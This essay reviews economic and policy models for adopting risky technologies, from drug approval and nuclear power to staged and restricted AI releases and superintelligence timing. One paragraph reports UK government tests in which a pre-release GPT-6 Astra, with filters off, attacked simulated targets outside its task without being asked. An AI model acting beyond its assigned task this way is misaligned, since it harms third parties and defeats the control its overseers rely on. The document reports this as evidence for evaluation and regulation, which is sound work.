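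Learning from use is unreliable too. In Gans's model, full adoption always reveals harm by the end of the first period, but asbestos cancers took decades to appear. If full adoption revealed harm only half the time, the cut-off for a reversible technology would fall from 39 per cent to 30. The reversible case also assumes that the damage stops when people stop using the product, which was not true of asbestos.

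The model's other questionable assumption is that learning requires large-scale use. In the model, if 5 per cent of the economy uses the technology, the chance of discovering harm is also 5 per cent. Yet a closely monitored drug trial can reveal many side effects by testing a tiny fraction of the eventual users. Suppose that using the technology in 5 per cent of the economy would reveal harm 90 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent chance of harm, starting at that scale is worth 0.54 if adoption is reversible, compared with 0.43 for full adoption. If adoption is irreversible, starting at that scale is worth 0.50, whereas Gans's original assumptions would rule out any use. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI* (2024), Gans calls for more small-scale experiments while people can still limit the damage, which is a more cautious policy than just speeding up adoption.

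Reversibility matters as much as learning. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that half of the sectors using the technology could not switch back. With 2.6 per cent growth, their formula would put the optimal share after 20 years at 78 per cent instead of 3 per cent if only a tenth were stuck. A government could therefore justify faster adoption by making it easier to reverse, for example by requiring hospitals to keep their staff able to work without an AI system. Halving the damage, d, in Gans's example also raises the cut-off for full adoption, from 39 to 66 per cent when adoption is reversible and from 15 to 34 per cent when it isn't.

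Both models also assume a planner who can control adoption everywhere. A government that waits while its rivals don't may learn from their mistakes, but it may also suffer the technology's harms without its benefits. Neither model separates winners from losers, so a technology that enriches one group by injuring another can pass if the net benefit is positive. Acemoglu and Lensman add that if regulation could prevent harmful uses without stopping good ones, faster adoption could become the best policy.

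### Extinction and risk aversion

Nobody could learn from a technology that killed everyone. Neither model accounts for that possibility, because both treat damage as lost output that a large enough gain elsewhere can make up for. Both also assume that people are risk neutral, meaning that people value a certain gain of 50 the same as an even chance of 100 or nothing.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, weighs economic growth from AI against the risk of extinction. In his first model, AI raises consumption by 10 per cent a year but brings a 1 per cent chance of human extinction for each year of use. Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times average yearly consumption. A 1 per cent risk of losing that year is therefore equivalent to losing 6 per cent of consumption, which is less than the 10 per cent gain. As people get richer, they value a year of life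 more highly relative to consumption. They should stop using the AI when a year of life is worth ten times their yearly consumption, because the expected loss then equals the gain.

How soon that happens depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, and people should run the AI for 40 years. They would end up 55 times richer but would have accepted a one in three chance of extinction. If γ is 2, consumption can raise well-being only up to a limit. People should then stop after four and a half years, 57 per cent richer, having accepted a 4 per cent chance of extinction. If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, the expected loss would equal 12 per cent of consumption from the start, and people should not use the AI at all, whether γ is 1 or 2.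 Jones made up these risks for illustration.

In a second model, people face the risk only once, when they adopt the AI. With γ at 2, they should accept a risk of up to about 5 per cent for growth of 10 per cent a year, and only 7 per cent for infinite consumption. If the AI also halved death rates, raising the average lifespan from 100 to 200 years, the acceptable risk would rise to 29 per cent, because longer lives do not lose their value in the way that extra consumption does.

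The acceptable risk becomes very high if people give the future nearly as much weight as the present. In one of Jones's examples, where AI brings infinite consumption and halves death rates, people should accept a 91 per cent chance of extinction. The figure is so high because the calculation adds up well-being over a very long future, in which longer lives also mean a larger population. Anyone who finds this conclusion absurd has a reason to doubt this way of counting well-being, at least for such choices.

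Jones's models leave out learning and waiting for better safeguards, which the other two were built to study. He notes that it may be best to delay using AI until researchers have made it safer, and to apply calculations like his only when they can reduce the risk no further. His method also treats a 10 per cent chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10 per cent of the population, because each person's risk is the same in both cases. Many people would consider extinction much worse and would accept less risk than his figures allow.

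## What caution costs

Economic models of adoption mostly measure the harm of waiting as lost output, but waiting can also kill people. If a new drug would save 5,000 lives a year, each year that a regulator spends studying it may lead to 5,000 preventable deaths, even if the regulator had good reason to be unsure. These deaths are easy to overlook because the patients die of a disease they already had, and nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved.

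### Why officials notice some harms more than others

President Kennedy gave Frances Kelsey a medal for keeping thalidomide off the American market, but an official who delays a good drug rarely attracts attention. *TPA Foot-Dragging Costs 30 Lives a Day*, from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, which campaigns against regulation, points out that television news never shows the grieving families of people who died waiting for a drug. Pandolfi's *The Invisible Graveyard* reports that Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the 1970s, said he could not find a single case in which a congressional committee had investigated the agency for failing to approve a drug. An official who wants to avoid blame may therefore demand more evidence than patients would want.

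The direction of this bias depends on what happens if the agency does nothing. A new drug stays off the market until the FDA approves it, but many chemicals and consumer products stay on sale until somebody bans them. Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, list reasons why agencies avoid acknowledging the hazards of such products. Acknowledging a hazard would lead the public to expect action, which might conflict with economic interests, and the industry might accuse the agency of causing hysteria. Fear of blame can therefore make agencies too slow to ban products as well as too slow to approve them.

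### The delay of beta-blockers

Beta-blockers, which slow the heart and reduce its need for oxygen, are the best-known American example of "drug lag", the late arrival of drugs already in use abroad. European doctors were using them widely by the mid-1970s, but the FDA held up approvals because some of the drugs had caused cancer in animals. In 1981 it approved one of them, timolol, for preventing second heart attacks, and said that this might save up to 17,000 lives a year. The New American, a conservative magazine, concludes that as many as 100,000 people died waiting, which is roughly 17,000 a year for six years. Pandolfi gives a figure of about 30,000 deaths for a three-year lag behind Britain.

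The larger estimate is doubtful because the figure of 17,000 is an upper limit and because patients benefit only if their doctors prescribe the drug. UCSF's *Wider use of beta-blockers after heart attacks could save thousands of lives* (2000) reported that many eligible patients were still not getting a beta-blocker almost 20 years after the approval. If 30 per cent of the possible benefit had reached patients in those six years, the total would be about 31,000.

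Six years may also be too long an estimate of the delay. Some trials had suggested a benefit by the mid-1970s, but much stronger evidence came from a Norwegian trial of 1,884 heart attack survivors, published in April 1981. Of the 945 patients on timolol, 98 died, compared with 152 of the 939 on a placebo. The FDA approved timolol the same year, so counting deaths from the delay only after this trial gives fewer than 17,000, even assuming every eligible patient would have received the drug. American doctors could also already legally prescribe another beta-blocker, propranolol, after a heart attack, because the FDA had approved it for other conditions in 1968.

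A faster FDA might also have approved practolol, a harmful beta-blocker. The pharmacologist William Wardell estimated that it could save 10,000 American lives a year. But it turned out to damage some patients' eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its British manufacturer withdrew the tablets from general use in the mid-1970s.

The delay probably did lead to deaths, because doctors are more likely to prescribe a drug for an approved use, but the figure of 100,000 requires a generous assumption at every step. The FDA was also not responsible for all such delays. The Cato Institute's *Rx More Regulation or Better Therapies* notes that Congress's auditors traced slow approvals partly to the drug companies' own practices. The FDA's defenders also argue that its protection against unsafe and useless drugs far outweighs the harm from delay, a view that the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Deadly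 Overcaution* describes and disputes.

Doctors later made the opposite mistake with the same class of drugs. A European guideline recommended beta-blockers to protect the heart during surgery on other parts of the body. It relied heavily on a trial led by a researcher who had chaired the guideline committee and whose work was later discredited. According to an analysis reported in *Use of β blockers during surgery may have caused 10 000 deaths* (Hawkes, 2013), following this advice may have caused up to 10,000 deaths in the United Kingdom.

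### Giving up nuclear power

Critics of precaution often argue that fear of nuclear power has killed people by prolonging the use of coal. *The Rise of Nuclear Fear*, a Scientific American guest blog post, blames that fear for an energy policy that killed hundreds of thousands of people through air pollution. To support such an estimate, critics need to show how many people the extra coal killed and that fear was the reason for burning it.

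Hansen and Tickner dispute the second point for the United States. Reactor orders collapsed before the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, mainly because borrowing had become expensive and electricity demand was growing more slowly than expected. In September 1974, American utilities had 191 reactors planned or under construction. Fourteen months later, they had deferred 122 of them and cancelled nine.

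Germany is a better test, because its government closed working reactors for safety reasons after the 2011 Fukushima accident in Japan. In a 2019 working paper, the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschênes and Akshaya Jha used hourly data from power plants to estimate how each plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal plants and imports had replaced most of the lost electricity. They calculated that the added pollution caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, a harm far greater than even high estimates of the benefits from lower accident risk and less nuclear waste.

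The death toll is an estimate based on earlier studies of how air pollution affects death rates, and it assumes that Germany would have built as much wind and solar power if it had kept its reactors. Supporters of the closures argue that they encouraged investment in wind and solar, and German coal use did fall over the decade. But it could have fallen faster if the reactors had kept running alongside the new plants.

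### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

These cases don't reveal how often precaution is a mistake. Hansen and Tickner tried to find out by collecting 88 cases that somebody had described as over-regulation, from published work and interviews. They counted a case as a "regulatory false positive" only if it met two conditions:

- A government suspected a risk and took measures to reduce it.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence", meaning 67 to 95 per cent, that the suspected risk did not exist.

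Only four cases qualified. The full list divides as follows:

| Category | Cases | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain |
| Evidence still uncertain or disputed | 32 | Mobile phones |
| Alarm that led to no regulation | 11 | MMR vaccine and autism |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 | Nuclear power |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat |
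| False positive | 4 | Saccharin |

The American government required warning labels on saccharin in 1977 because it caused bladder cancer in rats, but scientists later concluded that the mechanism behind those cancers did not apply to people. The FDA withdrew permission to irradiate canned bacon in 1968 and approved no more foods for irradiation until the 1980s, although later reviews found irradiated food safe. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize in case a crop disease returned in force, but the disease did not.

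In the fourth case, the precaution was to act quickly. In 1976 a new strain of swine flu infected soldiers at an American army base and killed one. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole population, and about 40 million people received the vaccine. The epidemic never came, but by mid-December doctors had reported 107 cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease, including six deaths. The disease was several times more common among vaccinated people. One government adviser had suggested producing the vaccine and storing it until there were clearer signs of an epidemic. This would have spared people the vaccine's risks if no epidemic came, but other officials thought distribution would then take too long if one did.

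### Why the count of four is disputed

The paper's definition of a false alarm makes examples hard to find. The MMR scare does not count because health agencies went on recommending the vaccine, although frightened parents refused it and British vaccination rates fell. The definition also excludes cases where the evidence remains unsettled, and showing that something is harmless is very difficult. The Scientific Alliance, in an article published by Cambridge Network, objects that the paper's judgement of "high confidence" is subjective and that the paper treats the risks of genetically modified crops as an open question.

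An earlier version of the review appeared as *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* (Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner, 2007). In *Regulatory False Positives*, Cox (2007) argued that it labelled risks "real" when nobody had demonstrated any harm, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as facts. Such a method could miss false alarms however many there were.

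The undecided cases matter a great deal. Among the 28 real risks and four false alarms, one case in eight was false. If all 32 undecided cases also turned out to be false alarms, the share would be 36 out of 64, or 56 per cent. (Some of them led to little regulation, so this is a loose upper limit.)

Even a perfect classification of the 88 cases could not give an error rate for precaution in general, because they are not a random sample of precautionary decisions. Many came from a few critics of regulation, including the American Council on Science and Health in *A Review of the Greatest Unfounded Health Scares of Recent Times*. The list omits precautions that worked and drew no complaints, which makes precaution look worse, and useful products that were never developed because of mistaken fears, which makes it look better. It also omits the beta-blocker delay.

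The sociologist Allan Mazur got a very different result when he examined another list, of 31 public alarms about technology from 1948 to 1971. He judged 18 valid and 13 mistaken, according to Resources' *True Warnings and False Alarms*. He assessed whether the warnings were true, not whether governments had over-regulated, and an earlier researcher had chosen the cases because they were controversial. Mazur also found that warnings based on ordinary research at recognised scientific institutions were more often true than those from officials or campaigners.

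### Hasty adoptions that went well

Collections of disasters are biased in favour of caution. The first volume of the European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) series contained only cases in which people ignored warnings and harm followed. Its editors asked industry for examples of unnecessary precautions and received none they considered suitable. To correct the bias, they would also have needed cases in which people adopted a technology quickly without great harm, which historians have less reason to write about.

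Researchers in Toronto first injected a diabetic patient, a 14-year-old boy, with insulin in January 1922. The extract was impure and did little good, so they purified it and tried again twelve days later, with much better results. An American company was selling insulin the following year, without anything like a modern trial. Children with diabetes usually died within a year or two of diagnosis, so most of those waiting for insulin would have died during several years of further testing.

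Asbestos, leaded petrol and thalidomide show how early adoption can go wrong, but not how often it does. To find that out, researchers would have to list technologies at the time of adoption and follow all of them, as Downing and colleagues did with new drugs the FDA approved over ten years. Even they could count only the harms of approved drugs, not the deaths of people who might have benefited from drugs the FDA had delayed.

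### Delay and the long-term future

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people who give great weight to future generations should care far more about safety than speed. He estimated that if humanity could eventually settle the surrounding galaxies, each second of delay would lose the potential for at least 100 trillion human lives. But if a civilisation could last a billion years, a delay of 10 million years would lose only 1 per cent of its future. Reducing the risk of permanent failure by one percentage point would gain about as much, so it would justify a delay of that length.

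The case for delay depends on giving people who might never exist the same weight as people alive today, and on not discounting the distant future. It also assumes that people will use the delay to reduce the risk.

Delay can even increase the risk if the present is unusually dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Existential Risk and Growth* (2020), later revised with the economist Philip Trammell, argues that humanity may be advanced enough to destroy itself but not yet rich enough to spend heavily on safety. As in Jones's models, people value survival more relative to consumption as they grow richer, so they spend more on protection. Faster growth could therefore shorten the dangerous period.

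Suppose a dangerous period of technological development would last 100 years and carry a 0.5 per cent risk of catastrophe each year, for a total risk of 39 per cent. If faster growth cut the period to 50 years, the total would fall to 22 per cent, or to 30 per cent if the yearly risk rose to 0.7 per cent. But faster growth lowers the total only if the danger depends on how long people spend at a given level of technology. If each new invention brings its own risk, inventing the same things in half the time leaves the total unchanged. The argument also assumes that governments and companies will spend their greater wealth on safety.

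*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* compares the risk of launching artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of what people can, with the risk of waiting. Waiting makes the launch safer but exposes humanity to other catastrophes in the meantime. Suppose the chance of such a catastrophe is 0.1 per cent a year, and safety research reduces the launch risk by a tenth each year. If the launch risk is 5 per cent, another year of research removes half a percentage point, so waiting is worthwhile. If it is about 1 per cent, the research removes only as much risk as the year of waiting adds. The post's author was surprised by how easily it could be rational for humanity to accept a risk of a few per cent. The result depends mostly on the yearly risk from other causes, which nobody knows.

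### Bostrom's model of when to launch superintelligence

Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people already alive, leaving future generations out. The paper assumes that they have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, arrived safely, it would cure ageing and extend this to 1,400 years. If its launch failed, everyone would die immediately. Launching at once, compared with never launching, then increases life expectancy if the chance of failure, x, satisfies

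(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which is true for any risk below about 97 per cent.

The same arithmetic would favour a technology certain to kill 96 of every 100 people, because the other four would live long enough to raise average remaining life expectancy from 40 years to 56. Life expectancy is therefore a poor guide to what is acceptable. Few people would stake the 40 years they have on a small chance of many centuries. Bostrom also includes versions of the calculation in which extra years gradually lose value.

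The paper also considers waiting while safety research continues. Let p₀ be the initial risk, m₀ the yearly death rate now (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400). If the risk falls by a fraction g each year, define r = −ln(1 − g). The best time to wait is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

or zero if this is negative. The formula gives these waits:

| Initial risk | Risk falls 1% a year | 10% a year | 50% a year | 90% a year |
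|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |
| 80% | 14.3 years | 13.8 years | 4.6 years | 1.9 years |
| Risk at which waiting stops paying | 69% | 19% | 3% | 1% |

When safety research is slow, waiting achieves little and people keep dying of other causes, so the best choice in the model is to accept an enormous risk. If the risk falls by 10 per cent a year, discounting future years at 3 per cent lengthens the wait in the 50 per cent row from 9.4 years to 11.3. If life after a successful launch were also twice as good, the wait would fall to 6.7 years.

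These short waits depend on leaving out future generations. Bostrom's earlier argument favoured such long delays because it counted the loss of those generations. The short waits also depend on superintelligence extending life enormously. If effective treatments for ageing arrived without it, a much longer wait could be justified.

The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the case for speed "abhorrent" in present circumstances (Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*). In an online discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, another critic predicted that people would quote the paper as general support for faster AI development. Bostrom replied that he would not endorse the paper's narrow perspective all things considered, but thought it could be part of a more complete view.

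The paper recommends no particular policy and lists many ways a pause could backfire. It could come too early, drive research into secret military programmes or become a permanent ban. Bostrom thinks a pause would be most useful once developers have a system capable of superintelligence but have not yet deployed it widely, because safety researchers could then test the system itself. In several versions of the model, it is best to reach that point quickly and then wait a few months or years. This strategy assumes that developers can hold the system back once it exists, and that they will do so if the tests go badly.

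## Releasing a technology in stages

A government or company can also release a technology in stages instead of waiting or releasing it to everyone at once. The developer starts with a small group of users. Before they begin, someone writes down what to measure and which results would justify expanding the release. Depending on the results, the developer or a regulator then widens the release, repeats the stage or withdraws the technology. Monitoring continues after full release because some harms appear only then.

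Choosing the measure in advance matters because people can usually find something encouraging in a set of results. Suppose a team checks 20 unrelated measures of a product that has no effect, and each has a 5 per cent chance of looking good by luck. The team has a 64 per cent chance of finding at least one success (1 − 0.95²⁰), compared with 5 per cent if it had named a single measure beforehand.

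### Drug trials

Drug companies test new medicines in phases. In phase 1, researchers usually give the drug to a few dozen people, often healthy volunteers, to find a dose they can tolerate. In phase 2, up to a few hundred patients take it, which gives a first idea of whether it works. According to *Step 3*, the FDA's guide to clinical research, phase 3 involves 300 to 3,000 participants and provides most of the safety data, and about 25 to 30 per cent of drugs move on from it. Phase 4 studies follow several thousand patients after approval.

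The rule of three shows why the steps should not grow too quickly. Even if one step injures nobody, the next could injure about 30 people if it includes ten times as many, and about 3,000 if it includes a thousand times as many.

### Accelerated approval in the United States

Since 1992 the FDA has let some drugs for serious diseases onto the market before anyone has shown that they help patients live longer or feel better. The company needs only a result, such as a shrinking tumour, that is reasonably likely to predict that benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial, after which the FDA can convert the approval to a regular one or have the drug withdrawn for that use.

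Most of these approvals are for cancer drugs, and several studies have examined how they turned out. The studies count each approved use separately, because a drug may work against one cancer and not another. *Factors in Time to Full Approval or Withdrawal for Anticancer Medicines* (Tibau, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) covers approvals from 1992 to 2022, and *Costs and benefits of early access to new cancer drugs* (Naci, Shahzad and colleagues, 2025) covers those from 2012 to 2020. *Clinical Benefit and Regulatory Outcomes of Cancer Drugs Receiving Accelerated Approval* (Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff) covers approvals that had more than five years to be confirmed. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* (2024) gives Liu, Kesselheim and Cliff's figures for approvals from 2013 to 2017.

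| Study | Approved uses | Converted | Withdrawn | Undecided | Benefit shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tibau and colleagues | 166 | 61% | 18% | 20% | Longer survival for 34 of the 102 converted uses |
| Naci and colleagues | 90 | 57% | 18% | 26% | Longer survival for 30% |
| Liu and colleagues | 46 | 63% | 22% | 15% | Longer survival or better quality of life for 43% |

The three studies include many of the same drugs, so they are not independent evidence. But in all of them, the FDA converted far more approvals than had shown the kind of benefit patients care about most. It often accepted another indirect measure as confirmation. RAPS, an association of regulatory professionals, reports that 7 of 19 conversions from 2021 to 2023 relied on tumour response rates, compared with none of 28 from 2013 to 2020. The FDA converted one approval even though the confirmatory trial had failed.

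Some of the other drugs may still have helped patients. For 33 of the 90 uses that Naci and colleagues studied, nobody knew whether patients lived longer, so the share that extended life could be anywhere from 30 to 67 per cent. Survival is also hard to compare in slow-growing cancers, because patients go on to receive other treatments.

Naci and colleagues estimate that early access to drugs gave patients on Medicare, the US government's health insurance for older people, about 76,000 extra years of life by the end of 2022. Three drug uses accounted for more than two-thirds of that gain. The extra cost was $20.1 billion, or about $263,000 per year of life gained, well above the $100,000 to $150,000 that American analysts usually consider good value. About 17 per cent of the patients received a drug for a use that its maker later withdrew.

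Once a drug is on sale, its maker has less reason to hurry a trial that could end those sales. Tibau and colleagues found that conversion to regular approval took a median of 2.8 years when the confirmatory trial was already running at the time of the initial approval, and 5.6 years when it wasn't. Companies may have started trials sooner for their more promising drugs, which would explain part of the gap. In December 2022 Congress authorized the FDA to require that the confirmatory trial be under way before the initial approval.

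### Why a tax may not be enough

Economists often prefer taxing harm to restricting a product, because a company that pays for the damage has a reason to limit it. Guerreiro and colleagues (May 2026) examine whether such a tax would work for AI. In their model, a developer can sell a product to everyone immediately, or test it on some users first and decide later whether to sell it to everyone. The product may harm people who never bought it, but nobody knows how badly. The developer is more optimistic than society, and the regulator cannot tell by how much.

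Charging the developer for actual damage works if the developer and society expect the same damage. Suppose instead that a product is worth $10 to each user, society expects each user to cause $15 of damage to others, and the developer expects $5. The developer charges $10, expects to keep $5 and releases the product, although society expects to lose $5 per user. Liability also deters less when a disaster would cost more than the developer could pay.

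A charge of $15 per user in advance would prevent that release whatever the developer believed. It would not produce a test of the right size, however. Guerreiro and colleagues assume that a test on μ users yields useful information with probability

π(μ) = (μ/κ)^α

where κ is the number of testers that makes information certain, and α, which is below 1, determines how much the first testers reveal. The table uses a κ of one million for illustration.

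| Testers | α = 0.1 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 1% | 0.03% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 10% | 1.6% |
| 250,000 | 87% | 50% | 29% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

With α at 0.5, 10,000 testers give a 10 per cent chance of an informative result, and doubling that chance takes four times as many testers. Suppose each tester causes $50 more expected harm than the product is worth to that person, and society values the information at $10 million. The best test then has 10,000 testers, which costs $500,000 and yields information with an expected value of $1 million.

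If a tax makes the developer bear the $50, an optimistic developer who is confident that the results will open up a large market may value the information at $20 million and choose 40,000 testers. By society's estimate, that test costs $2 million and gains $2 million, for no net gain. Raising the developer's cost to $100 per tester would bring this developer down to 10,000 testers, but a developer who shared society's view would then choose only 2,500. The regulator could ask developers what they believe and tax the optimists more, but then all developers would claim to be pessimistic to lower their tax.

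Guerreiro and colleagues instead propose a compulsory test, which the regulator caps at 10,000 users. Based on the results, the regulator either allows full release or orders the developer to withdraw the product. In the model, this works without anyone knowing the developer's beliefs, because every developer is at least as optimistic as society. Each therefore wants at least 10,000 testers and uses the whole allowance. A tax that confiscated all revenue above the cap would in effect impose the same limit.

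The result depends on treating society's beliefs as correct. If the regulator is too fearful, compulsory testing will hold back good products. The regulator also needs a rough idea of how much a test of a given size reveals, which may be hard to get for a new technology. If release is irreversible, testing has no value in the model, so the regulator either permits or forbids the product. That seems too strong, since a small trial could still inform the decision about everyone who had not yet used the product, as in Gans's model.

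### When only the company knows the results

Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that everyone can see the test results. Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) drop this assumption in *Robust Technology Regulation*. In their model, a company learns privately as it develops a technology, and the regulator does not know what the company might discover, how quickly, or whether it can discover anything. Koh and Sanguanmoo look for the policy with the best worst-case result.

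That policy charges the company a fixed fee at the start and nothing afterwards, and sets a hard limit on how far it may go. The policy gives the company no reason to ignore bad news below the limit, and the company cannot go past the limit however optimistic it becomes. The limit is there because a company can become steadily more confident without ever having good enough evidence. Suppose the company will continue as long as it puts the chance of danger below 25 per cent, while the regulator would accept only 10 per cent. If the company starts at 24 per cent and lowers its estimate slightly after each month without a disaster, it will never see a reason to stop, even during the long period when its estimate is above 10 per cent and the regulator would want it to stop.

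Koh and Sanguanmoo find that a regulator who is also learning should change the limit only as its own view of the danger changes, not automatically over time. The limit may therefore tighten as well as loosen. This regulator can adjust the limit repeatedly, whereas Guerreiro and colleagues' regulator makes one decision after one test. A regulator that adjusts the limit this way needs experts who can judge the technology without relying on the company's confidence.

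### Harms that small stages miss

Suppose a company starts with 100 users and multiplies the number by ten after every year in which nobody is hurt. After five years it has ten million. If the harm takes ten years to appear, all ten million will have used the product for years before anyone falls ill. Looking for an earlier warning sign may help, but the record of accelerated approval shows that indirect measures can mislead.

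Small stages also miss most effects of mass use. Releasing a product to 10,000 people in one town, rather than 10,000 across a country, could reveal its effects on local traffic or schools, but not on a national election.

Other harms appear the first time a technology is used. In 2006, researchers in London gave six healthy volunteers TGN1412, an antibody that stimulates immune cells. Attarwala (2010) reports in *TGN1412* that the dose was 500 times smaller than one found safe in animals. Yet all six developed life-threatening organ failure after the first infusion, though they survived. *Reviewing the role of healthy volunteer studies in drug development* notes that the researchers had dosed all six at the same time.

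European regulators responded with new guidance, which they revised after a volunteer died in a French trial in 2016. *Beyond Body Weight*, a review of how researchers choose doses, describes two of the changes that followed TGN1412. For high-risk drugs, researchers now base the first dose on the smallest amount likely to have any effect, and they treat one volunteer before the others. Treating one volunteer first might have spared five of the six, but it could not protect the first, and it would be little help with something that spreads beyond the test, such as an engineered microbe.

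### Restricted AI releases in 2026

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, a restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview. Guerreiro and colleagues describe it as a way to learn about the model's risks before wider deployment, and as an example of the voluntary testing that their paper models. Many people had considered such testing implausible when the paper was first presented. But a company can restrict a model for other reasons, such as giving software makers time to fix weaknesses, and it might then widen access once the fixes were done, whatever it had learned about the model.

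OpenAI restricted what GPT-6 Astra would do as well as who could use it. In *Path to Astra* (2026), it named the model as its first at the "Critical" level of cyber risk under its own safety framework. Two days later, on 3 September, it began releasing the model gradually. Axios reported in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) that only a small group of testers would get its full cyber functions, and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests. OpenAI says in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that it plans to expand access and loosen these safeguards through a programme called Daybreak.

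British government tests give a reason for the restriction. With OpenAI's cyber filters switched off, a pre-release version of Astra attacked simulated targets outside its task without being asked in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier model (The Next Web, *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests*, 2026).

It is harder to tell whether companies base the next step on such findings. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because of test results, but those came from internal testing, not a limited release. Restricted access alone does not show that Mythos or Astra had a staged release in the full sense. Better evidence would be a condition for widening or withdrawing the release that the company published beforehand, followed by results and a decision that matched the condition.

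The European Union relies partly on regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test products under official supervision. Britain's financial regulator introduced sandboxes in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since adopted them. Article 57 of the EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI. Unlike the compulsory tests in Guerreiro and colleagues' model, sandboxes are optional for companies. They can also loosen rules. Koh and Sanguanmoo quote the British regulator's description of a "safe space" where firms do not immediately face all the normal regulatory consequences.

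In July 2026 the EU postponed the Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Until those duties apply, companies may have less reason to enter a sandbox.

### Developing protection first

A staged release gives researchers time to develop protection. Differential technology development means speeding up technologies that reduce risk and slowing down those that create it. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* concentrates on speeding up the protective ones. Engineers can modify the dangerous technology, as they did when they added coded locks to nuclear weapons, develop separate defences, or create a safer substitute, such as the refrigerants that replaced CFCs.

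Sandberg prefers this partly because people get around bans. In his examples, bans work best on technologies that need large, visible facilities and that few people want. A protective technology needs only one willing funder, even if all the others wrongly turn it down. Researchers are already developing encryption to withstand quantum computers that are not yet powerful enough to break today's codes. Early spending can also make a substitute affordable. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of total shipments. At that rate, ten doublings reduce the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level.

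One objection is that people often cannot tell which technologies will protect them. Soviet censors let the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar because they saw no military use for it, and American engineers then used it to develop a stealth bomber. Nielsen (2024), in *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, points out that even a missile shield may increase danger by making its owner more willing to strike first. When Bostrom introduced differential technological development in 2002, he counted surveillance and superintelligence among the technologies that could reduce risk, but many people would now say that both increase it.

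Nielsen also objects that the approach tries to solve technology's problems with more technology, which shifts power towards the people who build it. He thinks Bostrom dismissed bans too quickly, since a ban, like a door lock, can be worth having even if it won't stop the most determined people. Sandberg accepts that the approach suits technologies with direct, measurable effects better than general-purpose ones. The case for using it is therefore strong for quantum-safe encryption and much weaker for a broad category such as "beneficial AI".

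### Preparing society to adapt

Restrictions on AI models become harder to maintain as more organisations learn to build them. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, another company offered the same performance for a tenth of that. Restrictions can also block good uses, since a model that refuses to discuss virology is less useful to people studying vaccines. Bernardi and colleagues therefore want governments and companies to prepare for AI capabilities that will spread anyway.

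They divide such preparation into avoiding harmful use, defending against it and remedying the damage. Suppose criminals use AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away passwords. The company can make the attack harder by keeping staff contact details private. It can defend itself by training staff to recognise such emails and by requiring a second person's approval before anyone opens sensitive files. It can limit the damage from a successful theft by planting false documents among the real ones.

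Adaptation can work, but it may be slow, and people may be harmed in the meantime. Bernardi and colleagues give the example of pedestrian deaths on British roads, which rose as cars spread and later fell, partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns. Preparing in advance prevents some of this harm, but only if somebody has foreseen the danger.

Adaptation can also shift costs away from the developer. If every hospital must train its staff to guard against AI-written fraud, hospitals pay for a problem they did not create, and the poorest hospitals will be the least prepared. A government could charge developers for the training, but it would face the same difficulty as with any tax on uncertain harm. Bernardi and colleagues present adaptation as a complement to restrictions, which remain necessary where a single failure could do damage no society could repair.
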